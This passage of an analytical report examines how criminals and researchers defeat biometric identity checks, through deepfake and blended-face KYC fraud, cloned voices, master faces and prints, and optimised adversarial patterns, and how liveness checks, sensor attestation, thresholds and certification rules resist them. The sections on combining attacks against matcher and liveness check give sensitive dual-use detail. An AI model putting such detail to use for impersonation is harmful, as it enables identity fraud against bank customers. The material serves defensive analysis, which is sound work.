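In June 2026, a Dutch court sentenced a 34-year-old man from Amsterdam to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. The bank asked new customers to upload an identity document and a selfie. He manipulated both images, sometimes by blending his own face with the one on the document, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. Callers posing as a bank's helpdesk then used the accounts for fraud. The man has to pay the bank a little over €13,000 in damages, and some of the callers' victims also lost money.

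Opening an account this way is easier than breaking into one, because the bank has no template of the customer yet. It compares the selfie *x* with the picture on the document, *y*, and accepts the customer if

*s*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≥ *τ*.

The attacker supplies both pictures. If the forged document passes its own checks, the attacker doesn't need to search for a fooling pattern, because two pictures of the same face will match. Two pictures that share a blended face may match too.

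In the Indian state of Gujarat, police arrested four people who had allegedly used AI to animate photographs of their victims so that the eyes blinked. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that the suspects showed these videos on screens during official identity checks and got past the liveness detection. They could then change the phone numbers linked to the victims' records in Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and use the access codes sent to the new numbers to open bank accounts and apply for loans. The total loss is unknown.

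The Indian government has warned that fraudsters draw people into video calls or online job interviews and ask them to look at the screen, blink, turn their heads or speak (Debroy, 2026, *MHA's Deepfake Alert Signals New Front In India's Battle Against Cyber Fraud*). This gives the fraudsters better material than a photograph, because liveness checks often require the same movements.

In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks to obtain digital certificates for signing documents. He used software that replaced his face with another person's. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) says the software failed for a moment and revealed his real face. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* adds that he injected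 the video instead of holding something up to the camera. Neither report mentions a financial loss.

Criminals can buy the tools for this. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* describes an MIT Technology Review investigation of 22 public channels and groups offering stolen biometric data, virtual cameras and other software. A 2024 ATLAS entry, copied by PromptRiskDB, covers ProKYC, a product that makes forged identity documents and fake selfie videos. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an authorised test in which the biometrics company iProov used widely available software of this kind to pass mobile identity checks in a test environment. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the criminal cases support it.

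Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification* cites a rough breakdown of attacks from an industry report by Liminal and Unico. Physical presentation attacks made up 30.9 percent, simple injection attacks 45.8 percent, and advanced deepfakes or manipulated monitors 23.3 percent. These add up to 100 percent, with no category for optimised patterns. Some may still have been used, since a pattern sent to the system as a file could count as an injection attack.

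Criminals have mostly used cloned voices to deceive people rather than automatic systems. A Florida man used one to pose as a well-known streamer and took about $260,000 in cryptocurrency from the organisers of a business project, and a court sentenced him to 47 months in prison, according to Engadget's *Man sentenced to 47 months in prison after using AI*. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that thieves used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram, which seems to be the same type of fraud. There does not appear to be a public case of a criminal using a cloned voice to pass a bank's automatic speaker check, although clones have passed such checks in tests.

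### Why attackers choose other methods

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the absence of optimised patterns mainly to economics. Criminals use the cheapest method that works, and defenders deal with the attacks they see most. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not computing an adversarial example.

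Two of their case studies support this. In July 2022, a company's phishing detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages. Most of these differed from everything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found that the attackers had used tricks known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

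This evidence applies only indirectly to biometrics, because the attacker in these cases wants a detector to miss something, and many different changes might achieve that. An impersonator has to match one particular person, which is much harder to do by guesswork, although an impersonator who has a photograph of that person usually doesn't need to guess.

The table compares the main options. The entries for cost and visibility are rough judgements based on the cases and experiments.

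| Method | Needed from the victim | Access to the network | Cost | Reliability | Risk of being seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or animation shown to the camera | a picture | none | very low | depends on the liveness check | high if anyone is present |
| Injected deepfake or blended face | a picture, often an identity document | none | low, with tools on sale | good enough to open 47 accounts at one bank | low, unless staff review the pictures |
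| Cloned voice | a recording | none | low | up to half of attempts in one test on phones | low on the telephone |
| Master face or fingerprint | nothing | the same matcher or a similar one | skilled work | low at strict settings | high at a camera, low online |
| Pattern aimed at one person | a picture or template | full access or many scores | skilled work | high in some software tests, unproven on live products | obvious for static, slight for glasses |

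An attacker needs a picture of a particular person to make a pattern that a recognition system mistakes for them. The attacker could use the same picture to make a deepfake, which takes less work and doesn't require access to the system's network.

Such attacks are also less reliable on real products. In a demonstration, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used an optimised attack to get printed photographs of people past a liveness check (*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*). The attack fooled the research model 96 percent of the time and the complete recognition system 88 percent of the time. In tests with 500 photographs, it fooled two commercial liveness checks 10.6 and 3.2 percent of the time. The researchers could not tune the attack to those products, so a determined attacker might do better, but would face the same limits on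 access.

The same team surveyed 40 people who worked in the industry. Of these, 78 percent thought conspicuous attacks were more harmful in practice than changes too faint to see, and all said low equipment cost was a main factor in how threatening an attack is. The respondents were anonymous and came from an online platform for paid tasks, so their expertise is uncertain. But their emphasis on low cost fits the Gujarat case, in which the suspects allegedly animated the photographs with widely available AI services such as Google's Gemini.

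Lack of access to the network explains only part of the attackers' choice. Trend Micro's *AI vs AI* says that some identity checks run small face-detection models on the customer's device, where researchers and hackers can study them. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41 percent of the mobile apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models. A capable attacker could therefore examine parts of some systems, though the final face matcher may run on the company's computers.

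An attacker also does not need to compute gradients to find an optimised pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, as the evolutionary search of 2014 did. Some criminals may have searched in this simpler way, even if none has ever computed a gradient.

### Would anyone know?

A successful impersonation leaves a log entry that looks like a normal login. The entry might give the time, the account and a match score above the threshold. Unless the company keeps the picture and someone later looks at it, no one can tell whether the camera recorded the customer, a deepfake or a printed pattern that looks like static.

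Companies often discover impersonation by luck. According to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*, the Dutch investigation began in May 2025 because one account had a woman's passport and a man's selfie. The mismatch was obvious, but the account had already been opened. Blik op nieuws' *Oplichter opgepakt die met deepfake tientallen bankrekeningen opende en misbruikte* reports that police caught the suspect sooner than they expected because he was carrying many bank cards at a border check. In Spain, the suspect's own software led to his discovery. Companies may also not disclose impersonation, which Biometric Update notes makes it hard to measure the success of the tools sold on Telegram.

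Half of the people surveyed by Cao and colleagues said that customers had already reported conspicuous attacks. This suggests that the public never hears about some incidents, but that category was broad, and the answers don't establish that any attacker had computed a pattern.

Another difficulty is deciding which attacks count as adversarial. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites more than 9,000 phishing pages that evaded a commercial detector, apparently the same pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, as evidence that real attackers are adopting adversarial techniques. It acknowledges that these attackers rely on their knowledge of phishing and may not use methods from image research. The two papers largely agree on what the attackers did but differ on what to call it. The results of searching an incident database also depend on which term is used.

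Under-reporting can hide only so much, however. Suppose each successful attack with an optimised pattern has a probability *d* of being noticed, correctly diagnosed and made public, independently of the others. The chance that *N* attacks produce no public report at all is

(1 − *d*)^*N*.

If *d*, the chance that any one attack is reported, is 1 percent, 100 attacks would leave no report 37 percent of the time, 300 attacks about 5 percent of the time, and 1,000 attacks almost never. If *d* is 0.1 percent, even 1,000 attacks would have a 37 percent chance of going unreported. The real value of *d* is unknown, and it must vary from attack to attack. A bank that investigated missing money and found a saved picture of static would know that something strange had happened, whereas a master face would look like an ordinary deepfake. The lack of reports so far is good evidence against widespread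 use of meaningless patterns, but weaker evidence against occasional use of realistic ones. It is little evidence against use by intelligence agencies, which have strong reasons to keep their methods secret.

### When a pattern would be worth the trouble

An optimised pattern has a real advantage when the attacker has no picture or recording of the victim, or wants to try a great many accounts and doesn't care which of them open. Both situations favour master samples. If preparing an attack costs *F*, each account costs a further *c* to try, and a share *q* of the accounts open, the average cost of each account opened after trying *n* accounts is

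(*F*/*n* + *c*) / *q*.

In the next table, a deepfake costs €200 to prepare, plus €20 per victim for pictures and documents, and works on one account in five. These figures are invented, as is the €5,000 for preparing master faces. Trying a master face or a stranger's photograph on an account costs 10 cents. The master face succeeds on about 1 account in 650 and the photograph on about 1 in 2,000, based on results for five attempts on Amazon's matcher at NIST's limit. The example leaves out liveness checks.

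| Accounts tried | Deepfakes of known victims | Master faces | Photographs of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €110 | about €32,600 | €200 |
| 10,000 | €100 | €390 | €200 |
| 1,000,000 | €100 | €68 | €200 |

With these assumptions, master faces become cheaper than strangers' photographs after about 24,000 accounts, and cheaper than deepfakes after about 93,000. But an attack on a million accounts would open about 1,500 and leave more than 998,000 with five failed attempts each. The large attacks that benefit most from an optimised pattern are therefore also the most likely to be noticed. They are impossible if the login also requires the customer's own phone. NIST's rules for federal systems similarly require a physical device.

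Stolen phones avoid both problems, because the thief has the device and each phone records only its own failures. The thief may also not know who the owners are. If 1,000 stolen phones had readers set to a false match rate of 0.01 percent, the best single DeepMasterPrint might open about 11 of them, and an ordinary finger at most one or two. This assumes that a physical copy works as well as the image file did, which nobody has shown, and that the phones are no stricter than the matcher in the experiment. The thief could also look for the owner's fingerprints on the glass, which is slower but requires no knowledge of the matcher.

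## What stops these attacks, and how well?

A phone or bank applies the same checks to a photograph, a master face and a sheet of static. The sensor, the liveness check and the matcher can each reject them, and the system allows only a limited number of attempts.

### What the sensor can rule out

An ordinary camera records only colour and brightness, so a flat picture can look the same as a real face in its images. A depth camera also measures distance. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to make a depth map, and also takes an infrared picture.

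A camera that measures depth can check whether the nose is closer than the average of the two cheeks. On a flat sheet, even a tilted one, a nose halfway between the cheeks is at exactly their average depth. If the cheeks are 38 and 46 centimetres away, the nose is at 42. On a real face looking straight ahead, the cheeks might be at 43 centimetres and the nose at 40. The test rejects both photographs and static printed on paper because they are flat. A three-dimensional mask can pass it, and so can patterned glasses, because the attacker wears them on a real face.

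Infrared cameras help against attacks that use screens, because screens give off visible light but very little infrared. A face shown on a tablet therefore looks dark to the camera. Printed colours can also look quite different in infrared.

Two microphones can help tell a mouth from a loudspeaker. Different speech sounds leave the mouth and nose at slightly different points, while a small loudspeaker produces them all in one place. If the path to one microphone is a centimetre longer, the sound arrives about 0.03 milliseconds later, or between one and two samples at 48,000 samples a second. The difference is detectable only when the source of the sound is close to the device, and a bank that receives a single telephone channel cannot measure it.

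Attackers can also target the sensor. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka used radio-frequency interference to put coloured lines into the pictures from an unmodified phone camera. They tested 50 faces, shown on a laptop screen, with seven matchers, one of them commercial. Up to 100 percent of genuine comparisons failed. The attack helps someone avoid recognition or lock an owner out, but it doesn't let them impersonate anyone. It falls outside the international definition of a presentation attack, so a product can pass every liveness test and still have this weakness.

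### Liveness checks

Active liveness checks require the user to do something, such as turn their head. Passive checks only analyse the picture or video for signs of a fake, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, the pixel grid of a screen or the wrong kind of reflection from skin.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines two error rates for them. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check classifies as live people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live people that it classifies as attacks. A third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), covers the whole system. It is the share of attacks that both pass the liveness check and match the victim.

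Testers calculate attack rates separately for each type of fake because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a system rejects every fake of 13 types but accepts half of those of a fourteenth, and testers use equal numbers of each type, it accepts only 3.6 percent of attacks overall. An attacker who knows about the fourteenth type would still get in about half the time.

The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned an independent test of 18 liveness checks, reported in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of the six active checks caught enough attacks to meet the department's standard, but only one of the 12 passive checks did. Eight of the passive checks met the standard for letting genuine people through, so passive checks more often failed by accepting attacks than by rejecting genuine people. The table gives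 percentages for the three systems with published figures.

| System | Type | Attacks missed (APCER) | Live people rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7 | below 0.5 |
| Idemia Public Security | active | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Unnamed | active | 0 | about 6 |

A check that scores 0 percent in a test may still let some attacks through. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*, which is 2 percent for 150 attacks. SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud* lists deepfakes, synthetic media, masks and digital displays among the threats in this phase of the programme, but does not mention patterns optimised against the check. The results are therefore best read as evidence of protection against ordinary fakes.

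### Data that bypass the sensor

A depth camera gives no protection if the attacker replaces its output. One defence is to check where the data came from. NIST suggests that the receiving system accept data only from a known sensor, or ask the device for an attestation, a digitally signed statement about its hardware and condition. If a central computer does the comparison, NIST requires the system to authenticate the sensor or device beforehand and to use a protected connection. NIST prefers comparison on the user's device, because a central system exposes many accounts to the same attack.

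Authentication does not show whether the scene in front of the camera is genuine. A trusted camera pointed at a tablet displaying a fake face still sends an authentic recording, so the system also needs a liveness check.

Another defence is to set the user a challenge that an attacker can't predict. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which gives two examples of such challenges, coloured light projected onto the face in a random order and a phrase that the user learns only at that moment. With four colours and five flashes there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible orders, so a video prepared in advance would have the right one about once in a thousand tries. Software that swaps faces during a live call can respond to the challenge as it happens, if it renders the light convincingly. FIDO therefore expects these challenges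 to work best against less sophisticated attackers.

Standards for testing these defences are recent. A European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, defines the attacks and explains how to plan a test. A proposed ISO/IEC standard with the same title has almost the same scope.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Static and stripes look nothing like the pictures a classifier learned from, so the obvious defence is to reject such out-of-distribution inputs. The simplest method is to reject any input that the network classifies with low confidence. Fooling patterns get high confidence, so this method fails against them unless the network has first been trained to be less confident on such patterns.

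Hein and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the usual training objective. In words, training minimises

average error on genuine pictures + *λ* × average, over noise images *z*, of the highest log-confidence at any *u* within *ε* of *z*.

The network therefore has to have low confidence on both the noise image and the worst image near it. Half the images in each round of training were noise. This did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the error was 8.44 percent, compared with 8.87 percent after normal training.

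The next table shows how well this works as a filter. For each CIFAR-10 network, the threshold accepts 95 percent of genuine test photographs, and the figures are the percentages of other inputs that it also accepts.

| Input | Normal training | Trained on noise | Trained on the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise altered by a search | 100 | 98.3 | 0.8 |
| House numbers | 78.3 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
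| Classrooms | 66.7 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| Adversarially altered photographs | 100 | 100 | 59.0 |

The method nearly eliminated the noise patterns, even though the test search ran five times as long as the training search. It did not help with photographs of classrooms, which have the structure of ordinary pictures but belong to none of the ten classes. The benefit also varied with the training data. When the researchers repeated their test with brightened noise, the network for house numbers was still more than 95 percent confident about half the images, while the CIFAR-10 network was that confident about 3.4 percent of them.

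A certified bound proves, within stated limits, that no fooling pattern exists, which a failed search for one can't do. Suppose one class's score exceeds the other's by 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two pixel values that can each lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference is greatest when *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0.4, which gives 1.0, so the confidence cannot exceed 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1)), or about 73 percent. Software can calculate such ranges through a network layer by layer, but they widen at each layer, and the final bound may be too loose to be useful. Hein and colleagues observed in 2018 that the existing guarantees were reasonable only for small networks. Researchers have since applied such bounds to out-of-distribution inputs, but a bound still covers only images within a set distance of the ones tested, and a striped pattern may lie far from all of them.

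Face detectors and fingerprint matchers may already reject static, but master faces and master prints look like the real thing and pass easily.

### Thresholds, attempts and a second factor

A stricter threshold greatly reduces the number of people a master print matches. It is much less effective against a pattern aimed at one person, because an attacker whose search reaches a score of 0.4 can often continue it until the score reaches 0.5.

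FIDO also limits how many fingers a user can enrol, because the combined false accept rate for all of them must not exceed 1 in 10,000. A reader with a rate of 1 in 50,000 per finger can therefore accept up to five fingers, and a reader with a rate of 1 in 10,000 can accept only one.

Limits on attempts matter most when the attacker needs many tries. NIST allows more attempts on systems with an adequate liveness check. This makes sense for fakes, but a stranger who presents their own face passes that check. Raising the limit from five attempts to ten doubles the stranger's chance of a match, from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000.

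A second factor, such as a cryptographic key stored on the customer's phone, stops a remote attacker even if the pattern fools the matcher. It offers little protection against someone who has stolen the phone.

Human reviewers can catch attacks that the software misses, but only if they have few enough cases to review. Suppose a bank checks 100,000 faces a day, 100 of them attacks, with a liveness check as accurate as Idemia's. The check flags about 97 attacks and 4,800 genuine customers. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 163 hours a day, and only one flagged case in 50 is an attack. The three or so attacks that the check misses never reach a reviewer unless the bank also examines a sample of accepted logins.

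### Putting the checks together

Suppose an account allows five attempts, the matcher has an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and the liveness check misses 1.7 percent of fakes. If the two checks fail independently, with probabilities *p* and *a*, the chance of getting in within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p* × *a*)^*k*.

The table applies this to four attackers. The figure for master faces uses the earlier result on Amazon's matcher, where five master faces impersonated about 1 person in 650. The 95 percent in the last row is an assumption.

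| What the attacker presents | Matcher accepts | Liveness check passes | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own live face | 0.01% | almost 100% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| A photograph of a stranger | 0.01% | 1.7% | about 1 in 118,000 |
| Master faces on a screen | about 0.03% | 1.7% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| A photograph of the customer | 95% | 1.7% | about 1 in 13 |

Master faces do worse here than the attacker's own face. They match about three times as many people, but they have to get past the liveness check, which a living person passes automatically. That check would have to miss about a third of fakes before master faces became the better choice. The customer's photograph is by far the greatest danger, because the matcher rarely rejects it and only the liveness check can stop it.

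This calculation would be wrong if *a* were an IAPAR, which already includes the matcher's decision. Multiplying an IAPAR of 7 percent by an FMR of 1 in 10,000 would count that decision twice and make the system look thousands of times safer than it is.

#### One input for both checks

Multiplying the rates also assumes that passing one check tells us nothing about passing the other. The exact formula is

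P(accepted) = P(match) × P(passes liveness, given a match),

and the last term can be much larger than the average for ordinary fakes. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 candidate inputs on a copy of the system. The matcher accepts 10 of them and the liveness check passes 20. Multiplication gives 1 percent of 2 percent, or 0.02 percent, so we would expect only a fifth of one input to pass both. But if a single input does pass both, the attacker discards the other 999 and presents that one.

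A directed search makes such an input easier to find. With *ℓ*(*x*) for the liveness score and *λ*′ for its threshold, the search looks for an *x* that raises the smaller of the two margins,

min(*s*(*f*(*x*), *t*) − *τ*, *ℓ*(*x*) − *λ*′).

Once this number reaches zero, the input passes both checks. Adding a check still helps, because fewer inputs will work and the two requirements may conflict, but it helps less than the separate error rates suggest.

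The extra requirement can make little difference to an attack's success. The printed photographs that Cao and colleagues optimised fooled the complete research system almost as often as they fooled its liveness check alone. They did much worse against two commercial checks, but one of those products still missed 10.6 percent of them. If the check in the table missed that share of fakes instead of 1.7 percent, the customer's photograph would succeed within five attempts about 41 percent of the time instead of 8 percent, assuming the attempts are independent.

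### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a liveness check with a fixed set of masks and photographs measures only how well it handles those masks and photographs. An adaptive attacker studies the check and looks for something it misses. Similarly, the network that Hein and colleagues trained on plain noise looked perfect in a fixed test but almost useless once a search had altered the noise.

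Later attacks have broken many defences against adversarial perturbations. Apart from formal guarantees, the only type Hein and colleagues could name that had not been broken was adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacks made against it during training. In its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST also warned that stronger attacks have defeated many proposed defences, and called for tests with attackers who adapt.

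Recent surveys of biometric systems reach similar conclusions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, divide the defences for face matchers into adversarial training and preprocessing. Preprocessing methods try to detect altered pictures, remove the alteration from every picture, or clean only pictures that a detector flags, to avoid spoiling genuine ones. They find that adversarial training protects against particular attacks but leaves the matcher vulnerable to others. An attacker can include a preprocessing step in the search for a picture that fools the matcher.

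Kamel and colleagues describe a class of attacks on voice recognition that target both the anti-spoofing check and the speaker matcher. They call existing checks largely reactive, because designers build them in response to known fakes, and conclude that adaptive attacks can bypass them. The studies they cover used different recordings, systems and measures, so the survey doesn't give a single figure for how much protection remains. Similarly, in the 2025 experiments with SPOOF, retraining on fooling images barely reduced the success of a longer search with static on two of three networks.

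Nearly all of this evidence comes from research systems whose internals or scores the attacker could see. Attackers would find it much harder to adapt to a deployed product that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" and locks after five failures. It becomes easier if they can buy the same software and practise on it, as Paik and colleagues did with Amazon's matcher. A fair test would therefore give the tester a copy of the product and time to practise, then count successes under the real limit on attempts.

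### What rules and certificates require

NIST's login guidelines set the strictest rules for federal systems. Their false match limit of 1 in 10,000 replaced an earlier limit of 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The limit applies to every demographic group, including each sex and range of skin tones. The guidelines forbid voice comparison, so master voices should never be a threat to federal logins. For liveness detection, they recommend an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7 percent but don't require it.

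FIDO certifies commercial products at four levels, with these limits in laboratory tests:

| Level | People in the accuracy test | False accept rate | Fakes accepted, for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 7% |

The number of people limits what such a test can show. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, and if none of these match by mistake, the false match rate is probably below 1 percent by the 3/*n* rule. Testing 245 people gives 29,890 pairs, which is enough to support a claim of about 1 in 10,000. At the levels with only 25 people, the manufacturer has to support the stricter figure with its own data.

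Each product is tested against 14 types of fake. Products that compare a selfie with an identity document must also keep the overall rate of successful fakes below 4 percent. The system in the earlier example, with one serious gap, would meet that limit but fail the one that applies to each type. The rules have tightened over time. A draft from January 2018 let some types of fake succeed almost half the time, and FIDO added deepfake videos to the tests in 2023.

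FIDO warns that the false accept rate does not measure how well a product resists dedicated attacks, and none of FIDO's limits applies specifically to patterns optimised against the product. The manufacturer of a remote face check only has to document its protections against injection attacks, and the laboratory checks the documents without attempting an attack. Google likewise grades fingerprint and face sensors on Android phones by how often they accept strangers and fakes.

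Certification is beginning to cover injection attacks. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added criteria for detecting them, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

The European Union's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with fooling patterns. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no test. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in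 regulated products. The list does not include ordinary image search or systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as a phone lock or a bank login. Cars come mainly under separate rules for vehicle approval.

### Search engines and cars

A shop's picture search has no enrolled user and no reason to check for a live person. Ranking results by other evidence as well, such as descriptions and sales, limits how much a picture alone can affect them. Corrections for hubs work well against pictures designed to match everything. The operator can also watch for pictures that suddenly rank first in many unrelated searches.

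In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an alarm for any picture that came first in at least 250 of the 25,000 searches would have caught the deliberate hub for all topics and ignored the natural hubs. But it could miss a hub made for a single word. If 500 of the searches contained that word and the hub came first in 28.6 percent of them, that would be only about 143 searches, too few to set off the alarm. The operator could set a separate limit for each topic, but that would also flag pictures that are popular for good reasons. Checking the accounts that upload pictures may be more effective, since an attacker has to get the picture into the collection.

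For cars, the equivalent of a stricter threshold is to require several detections of a sign before the software stores it. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 30 or 50 percent probability of succeeding each time.

| Rule for remembering a sign | Success at each moment | False sign appears | Real sign stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 30% | 97% | almost never |
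| Five detections | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| One detection | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Five detections | 50% | 62% | 38% |

The stricter rule makes the car less likely to detect a false sign, but it also makes a real sign easier to hide, and missing a stop sign can be worse than stopping for a false one. The rule also delays the car's response. It might do little against the posters that Ma and colleagues tested if the camera misread them nearly all the time.

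A car can instead limit what it does based on the camera alone. It might show the driver an unexpected speed limit at once, but slow down only gradually until a map or another sensor gives some support for it. The safest response to a stop sign is less clear, because the car has to treat a new temporary sign as genuine even when no map shows it.
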